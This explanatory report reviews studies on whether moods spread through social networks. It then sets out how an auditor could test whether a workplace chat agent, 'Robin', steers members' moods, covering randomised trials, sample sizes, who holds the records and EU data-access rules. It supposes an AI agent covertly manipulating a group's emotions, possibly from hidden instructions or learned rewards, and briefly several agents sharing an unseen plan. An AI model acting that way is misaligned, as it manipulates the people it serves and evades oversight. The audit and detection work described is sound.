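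### Why friends' moods match

Friends may be in similar moods because one caught the other's mood (contagion), because they became friends through already being alike (homophily), or because the same events happened to both. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates this with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Joey's friend Ian might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, or because they became friends through a love of roller coasters and both seek thrills. Or they might both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 as it collapses, when jumping is safer than staying.

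The reason matters when intervening, because holding Joey back stops Ian from jumping off the bridge only if Ian would have copied him. Similarly, cheering up one member of a group cheers up the others only if moods spread.

### Happiness in Framingham

Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Dynamic spread of happiness in a large social network*, tried to separate these explanations with data from the Framingham Heart Study. The study began examining residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948 and later added their children. To keep in touch with participants, the study's staff had kept handwritten notes of their relatives, homes, workplaces and at least one close friend. Fowler and Christakis turned these notes into a map of social ties and followed 4,739 people from 1983 to 2003. They counted as happy anyone who gave the top answer to all four questions about the past week, such as how often they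 had enjoyed life, and about 60 per cent of people met this standard.

Fowler and Christakis found that people were 15.3 per cent more likely to be happy if someone directly connected to them was happy. The figure was 9.8 per cent for a friend's friend and 5.6 per cent for someone three steps away. Similar people forming ties, or connected people experiencing the same events, could produce this pattern, so they also looked at change over time. Their model predicted each person's happiness from that person's happiness at the previous examination and from a contact's happiness at both examinations.

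| Who became happy | Rise in the other person's chance of being happy (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby friend, when each had named the other | 63 | 12 to 148 |
| Nearby friend whom the person had named | 25 | 1 to 57 |
| Nearby friend who had named the person, but not the reverse | 12 | −13 to 47 |
| Spouse in the same home | 8 | 0.2 to 16 |
| Sibling within a mile | 14 | 1 to 28 |
| Next-door neighbour | 34 | 7 to 70 |

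With about 60 per cent of people happy overall, a 25 per cent rise means that a person's chance of being happy goes from roughly 52 per cent to 65 per cent. Friends who lived more than a mile away had no detectable effect, and neither did coworkers.

Fowler and Christakis argue that the results for friends point to contagion. If a factory closure had upset both friends, it should not matter which of them had named the other. But the three intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance. Oddly, a next-door neighbour seems to matter more than a spouse. Fowler and Christakis suggest that people take emotional cues mainly from their own sex, and every married couple in the sample was a man and a woman.

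The examinations took place around 1986, 1996 and 2000, and the questions in each covered a single week, so the study couldn't follow a mood passing from one person to another. At most it could show that longer-lasting changes in happiness were correlated between people.

### Acne, height and unseen similarities

In *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008) applied similar methods to several thousand American teenagers. Having a friend with acne appeared to multiply a teenager's odds of acne by 1.62, and having a friend with headaches appeared to multiply the odds of headaches by 1.47. Each extra inch of a friend's height appeared to add about a fifth of an inch to a teenager's own. When they allowed for the teenagers' shared surroundings, all three effects shrank and lost statistical significance.

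Christakis and Fowler (2011), in *Social Contagion Theory*, reply that the acne and headache results had never been significant at the usual level. The interval for acne ran from 0.91 to 2.89, where 1 means no effect. They add that a teenager whose friend complains of headaches may find it easier to complain too. Their defence is weaker for height, which was clearly significant before the adjustment. They suggest that friends who share eating, exercise or smoking habits might grow alike. *Can longitudinal generalized estimating equation models distinguish network influence and homophily?* describes a simpler explanation, also from Cohen-Cole and Fletcher, that ordinary growth can look like a friend's influence if the model mishandles how each teenager's own height persists over time.

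Shalizi and Thomas raise a more fundamental objection. If an unrecorded trait affects both whom people befriend and how they behave, one friend's past behaviour will predict the other's future behaviour even if neither influences the other. If Ian and Joey are friends, Joey's past behaviour reveals something about his trait, the friendship suggests that Ian's is similar, and Ian's trait predicts what he will do. Allowing for Ian's own past behaviour doesn't remove the link. Two worriers, for instance, might become friends and both grow unhappier as retirement approaches.

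Researchers could solve this by measuring every relevant trait, but *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) argues that available social network data are very unlikely to include them all. Shalizi and Thomas built a simulated network in which nobody influenced anybody, and the direction of friendship still appeared to matter. This can happen if people named as friends differ systematically from those who name them, and an unmeasured trait affects behaviour more strongly in some people than in others.

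Christakis and Fowler doubt that real social networks often meet both conditions. They cite a simulation by Iwashyna and colleagues in which their type of model detected influence reliably, even when people had chosen friends by an unseen trait. But they acknowledge a weakness specific to moods. In their work on obesity, a friend hundreds of miles away seemed to matter as much as one next door, which made shared surroundings an unlikely cause. Happiness, however, was linked only between people living close together. It may spread only through face-to-face contact, or the same local events may have affected both people. Neighbours elsewhere on the block showed no detectable link, so any shared cause must be very local, such as a building site between two houses.

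Tyler VanderWeele calculated how strong an unmeasured influence would have to be to account for such results. He found the results for obesity and quitting smoking reasonably robust, and those for happiness and loneliness somewhat less so. The Framingham study is therefore suggestive evidence that happiness spreads, though Liu and colleagues describe its participants as a good group for examining emotional contagion.

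### Rain in another city

Fowler and Christakis later worked with Coviello and colleagues on the Facebook study that used rainfall, as did Adam Kramer, who designed the News Feed experiment. The team used LIWC to find positive or negative words in posts from the 100 largest American cities on 1,180 days between January 2009 and March 2012.

Rain served as an instrumental variable, an outside influence that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause.

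1. Check that rain changes what people write. On a rainy day, people wrote 1.19 per cent fewer positive posts and 1.16 per cent more negative ones.
2. Take a city on a day when it is dry, and find out how much rain is falling on its residents' friends in other cities.
3. Use that rain to predict how the friends' posts will change. The prediction leaves out the friends' temperaments and everything else they have in common with the people in the dry city.
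4. Test whether posts in the dry city change along with the prediction.

Rain falls on cheerful and gloomy people alike, so homophily can't easily create the link. The researchers also adjusted for some cities always being more cheerful than others and for days, such as holidays, that affect everyone.

The estimate is a ratio:

spread = change in friends' posts / change in posts by the people it rained on.

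The study estimates that when rain reduces positive posts by 100 among the people it falls on, their friends write 175 fewer positive posts, a ratio of 1.75 (interval 1.51 to 1.99). For negative posts the ratio is 1.29 (1.19 to 1.38). Each extra positive post also reduced friends' negative posts by 1.80, and each extra negative post reduced their positive posts by 1.26. A rainy day in New York produced an estimated 1,500 extra negative posts there and about 700 among friends elsewhere. The second figure is less than 1.29 times the first because it excludes friends who also live in New York.

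The method depends on rain reaching people in the dry city only through their friends' emotional posts. Talk about the weather might have spread instead of the emotion, but the estimates barely changed when the researchers allowed for the number of posts about weather. They also checked that future weather did not appear to affect today's posts. However, rain could still affect people in the dry city in other ways, such as by cancelling a visit, delaying a flight or spoiling a match that fans in both cities are watching.

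*Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2025) shows how common this problem may be. Researchers have used weather to study the effects of many things, and every such study implies another route by which weather could affect an outcome. Mellon reviewed 289 studies and identified 194 possible violations of the assumption that weather affects the outcome only through the factor being studied. Some of these violations could plausibly be strong enough to overturn many published results.

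The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. The model relates a person's posts to the average of their friends' posts. With a spread of 1.75, a rise of one percentage point in the share of positive posts among all of someone's friends would raise that person's own share by 1.75 points. If the estimate were literally true, the friends would then respond too, and the effect would grow without limit. In the News Feed experiment, by contrast, hiding friends' positive posts barely changed what people wrote. The two studies measured different things, but rain may well have affected people in dry cities in ways other than through posts.

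The outcome was again a count of posts containing emotional words, so the study can't show how anyone felt. It also can't measure contagion between people in the same city, because the same rain falls on all of them. Unlike the News Feed experiment, the study altered nobody's feed, and a university review board waived the need for consent.

### Tweets and a shuffled baseline

Ferrara and Yang had no outside influence on mood, such as rain, to use. They collected tweets that 3,800 Twitter users posted during one week in September 2014 and, for each one, the tweets that accounts its author followed had posted in the previous hour. They kept only cases with at least 20 of these earlier tweets. For comparison, they pooled all the earlier tweets and sampled from them at random.

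Before users posted something negative, 21.63 per cent of the tweets in their feeds had been negative, compared with 17.29 per cent in the random draws. Before they posted something positive, 38.94 per cent had been positive, compared with 34.44 per cent. Both gaps, of about four and a half percentage points, are consistent with contagion.

Homophily, the tendency of similar people to connect, would also produce the differences Ferrara and Yang found between users' feeds and random draws from everyone's feeds. A habitually gloomy user who follows gloomy accounts will always have a more negative feed than the random draws. Ferrara and Yang acknowledge that if homophily alone were at work, their result would not imply any contagion. A better baseline would compare each user's feed before a negative tweet with the same user's feed at other times. That would remove the effect of lasting similarities,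 but not of shared events such as a lost football match.

Ferrara and Yang estimate that contagion affected more than half the tweets of about one user in five. But they counted a tweet as affected whenever its tone matched what the feed predicted, and with only three possible tones, many tweets would match by chance. They also didn't know which tweets people had read.

In both studies, inferring contagion from a correlation requires an assumption. The rainfall study relies on rain in one city affecting people in other cities only through emotional posts, which might be roughly true. Reading the Twitter gaps as contagion requires assuming that people don't resemble the accounts they follow, but they usually do.

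### Comparing chats with and without the agent

Because someone controls the AI agent, an auditor can run an experiment instead of waiting for a natural event such as rain. The auditor could choose at random which chats get the agent and then ask all members privately about their moods. To test for mood steering, it would be better to give every chat the agent and randomise only whether it is told to keep spirits up. Otherwise people might feel better just because the agent does something useful, such as finding someone to take their shift.

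The number of people the auditor needs in each arm of the test depends on the effect size d:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

This formula treats everyone as separate, but members of one chat, like members of one of Barsade's committees, provide less information than the same number of strangers. To correct for this, the auditor multiplies n by

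1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of people per chat and ρ is the share of the variation in mood that lies between chats. If ρ is zero, chat members are no more alike than strangers. If it is 1, they all feel the same, and each chat counts as one person.

For an effect of 0.1 in chats of eight people with ρ = 0.1, the calculation is

15.7 / 0.1² = 1,570 people

1 + (8 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.7

1,570 × 1.7 / 8 ≈ 334 chats

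in each arm, or 5,344 people altogether. The true value of ρ could be higher. In Barsade's second study, group membership came to explain 24 per cent of the variation in mood, so the table also shows ρ = 0.24.

| Effect (d) | Where an effect of this size appears | People per arm, if separate | Chats per arm, ρ = 0.1 | Chats per arm, ρ = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | Pleasant against unpleasant actor in Barsade's committees | 40 | 9 | 14 |
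| 0.2 | Average facial feedback effect | 393 | 84 | 132 |
| 0.1 | Assumed for a mildly effective agent | 1,570 | 334 | 526 |
| 0.02 | Emotional words in the News Feed experiment | about 39,000 | 8,341 | 13,149 |

(With only 9 or 14 chats per arm, the formula is slightly optimistic, and a careful auditor would add a few.)

A firm with a few warehouses could therefore detect an agent with as large an effect as Barsade's actor, but probably not one with an effect of 0.1. The company that sells Robin to thousands of employers could detect either. Outside researchers can't easily detect such effects with browser extensions, which change one person's screen at a time.

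A small audit can also give false reassurance. With 50 chats per arm and ρ = 0.1, an effect must be at least about 0.26 for a test to detect it four times in five. If an agent's true effect were 0.1, the test would probably miss it, and the operator could truthfully report no significant effect. An auditor should ask for the confidence interval, which would show whether the test had ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

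Some agents already produce the randomness an audit needs. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, for example, the scheduler chose at random whether the AI teammate posted. If Robin worked that way and the software recorded each draw, an auditor could compare what people wrote after complaints Robin answered with what they wrote after complaints it skipped. Because chance would decide which complaints got a reply, the comparison would not be skewed by Robin being busiest on bad days. The auditor would have to leave out Robin's own messages, and would still need a questionnaire to measure what people felt rather than what they wrote.

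An audit of this kind is itself an experiment on people's moods, so the auditor should ask for the members' consent first, without telling them which version their chat will have.

### What one member can learn from experience

Dana could try the test on herself by recording her mood every evening while someone switched Robin on or off at random each day and revealed the dates only at the end. If Robin shifted her mood by 0.1 of its usual day-to-day variation, and each day's mood was unrelated to the previous day's, she would need 1,570 days with Robin and as many without, which is more than eight and a half years. If Robin's effect were as large as that of Barsade's actor, 80 days would be enough.

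In real life nobody switches Robin off for her, so she has no evenings without Robin for comparison and can't find out whether she would have stayed angry without the joke. The mood she remembers also depends on the rota, her sleep and what her colleagues said.

She can still learn a lot about what Robin does. After a few months she might notice that it answers complaints within seconds, that it nearly always jokes, and that the conversation rarely returns to the complaint. This pattern is a good reason to ask the manager what Robin is for, but it doesn't prove that anyone instructed Robin to steer mood, because a language model might be cheerful by default. She also can't tell from one chat whether Robin behaves the same way at other sites.

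### Who holds the records

The evidence Dana lacks is mostly in other people's hands.

| Record | Who usually has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The manager and the software provider | Whether changing mood was the purpose |
| Message logs, including timing and any mood scores | The provider and perhaps the employer; members see only what appears in the chat | What the agent did, and in response to what |
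| Experiment assignments | The provider or platform that ran the test | Which groups had which version, and so whether the agent changed anything |
| Private reports of mood | Usually nobody, unless someone asked at the time | Whether people felt different |

No single record is enough to show that an agent steered a group's mood. The agent's instructions don't establish its effect, because an instruction to cheer people up might not work, and an agent could change a group's mood without one. Instructions can also change from week to week, so an auditor needs dated versions to match with the logs.

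In the EU, Dana can ask her employer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, which should include any score of her mood, but she has no similar right to a vendor's test results for thousands of other chats.

### What researchers can request under Article 40

EU law lets researchers request such records from the largest online services. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act covers platforms and search engines that at least 45 million people in the EU, about a tenth of the population, use each month. A staff chat at a warehouse is far too small to qualify. Peers notes in *Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Commission added Reddit and Roblox as platforms in August 2026 and ChatGPT as a search engine. Bruns reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) that the Act has no separate category for very large AI services.

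Researchers once depended on whatever data the platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán. They can now ask a platform directly for data that is already public, provided they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and request only what they need (European Commission, 2025). For data that isn't public, a national authority called a Digital Services Coordinator must first approve them as "vetted researchers". Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that they must consider whether public data would be enough before they apply.

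Both routes are open only to research on systemic risks in the EU, though vetted researchers may also study measures against those risks. The Act counts serious harm to people's mental well-being among these risks. A study of mood steering on a large platform could therefore qualify, but a study of a harmless effect on a few groups probably could not.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure and gives examples of what vetted researchers may request, including what individual users saw and how they responded, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests of new features. An outsider would have needed these kinds of records to discover the News Feed experiment. A platform can't refuse automatically on commercial grounds, though the coordinator may require researchers to work in a secure environment.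 A platform may be able to show that it has no access to the data, for instance because of encryption, which could prevent researchers from studying many private group chats.

The examples don't mention an AI agent's instructions. The list is open, so researchers could still ask for them, but a platform might object that instructions aren't data. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) points out that neither the Act nor the regulation defines "data", and argues that platforms interpret the word narrowly, as predefined sets of anonymous numbers. The platform also might not have the instructions. In the Zurich experiment, the researchers had them, while Reddit had the AI accounts' comments.

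Researchers also have to know what to ask for. Platforms must publish catalogues of the data they hold, but the catalogues don't have to be complete. If a platform ran a secret test on mood and left it out of the catalogue, a researcher could still ask for data on tests of that kind, but would first have to suspect that one existed.

The procedure has started slowly. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a research team's application for TikTok data, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected it on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, for failing five of the seven criteria. Among other things, the team hadn't sufficiently proved that it was independent of commercial interests or could keep the data secure. Two of its members had even taken part in a pilot on how to implement Article 40.

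The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). Brandstätter reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained access through the new procedure (*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). The Commission can penalise platforms that don't comply, and has already fined X in a case involving researchers' access to public data, but a researcher's funding may run out before a fine is imposed.

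### Two quicker checks

An auditor could read Robin's instructions in a few minutes and, in the warehouse case, would see that the manager had told Robin to keep the mood up. But instructions such as "reduce complaints" or "keep people chatting" could have the same effect without mentioning mood. The provider might also have added instructions that the manager never saw, and an agent like the one in the IBM design could learn to steer mood from its rewards. An auditor should therefore ask for the manager's instructions, the provider's instructions, and the rule that defines what the agent is rewarded for.

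The other check is to compare how the agent replies to calm and angry groups. An auditor could write two versions of a chat in which someone asks to swap a Friday shift, one where everyone is calm and one where everyone is furious about the rota. A language model's answers to the same chat can vary, so the auditor should run each version many times. If the agent usually gives the calm group a list of available colleagues and the angry group a joke, it is responding to mood.

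The difference in wording could be ordinary tact, since a considerate person would also speak differently to an angry group. Running the test again without the mood instruction would show how much of the difference the instruction causes. The comparison can also miss steering. An agent that is always cheerful to everyone would treat both groups alike. Another might steer by choosing whom to answer or how quickly, which a comparison of wording would not detect. A system that adapts to a group over several months might behave differently in a newly written chat.

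An auditor who tested one agent at a time would also miss a plan that several agents share. To detect such a plan, the auditor would have to run the agents together and read the messages they send one another.
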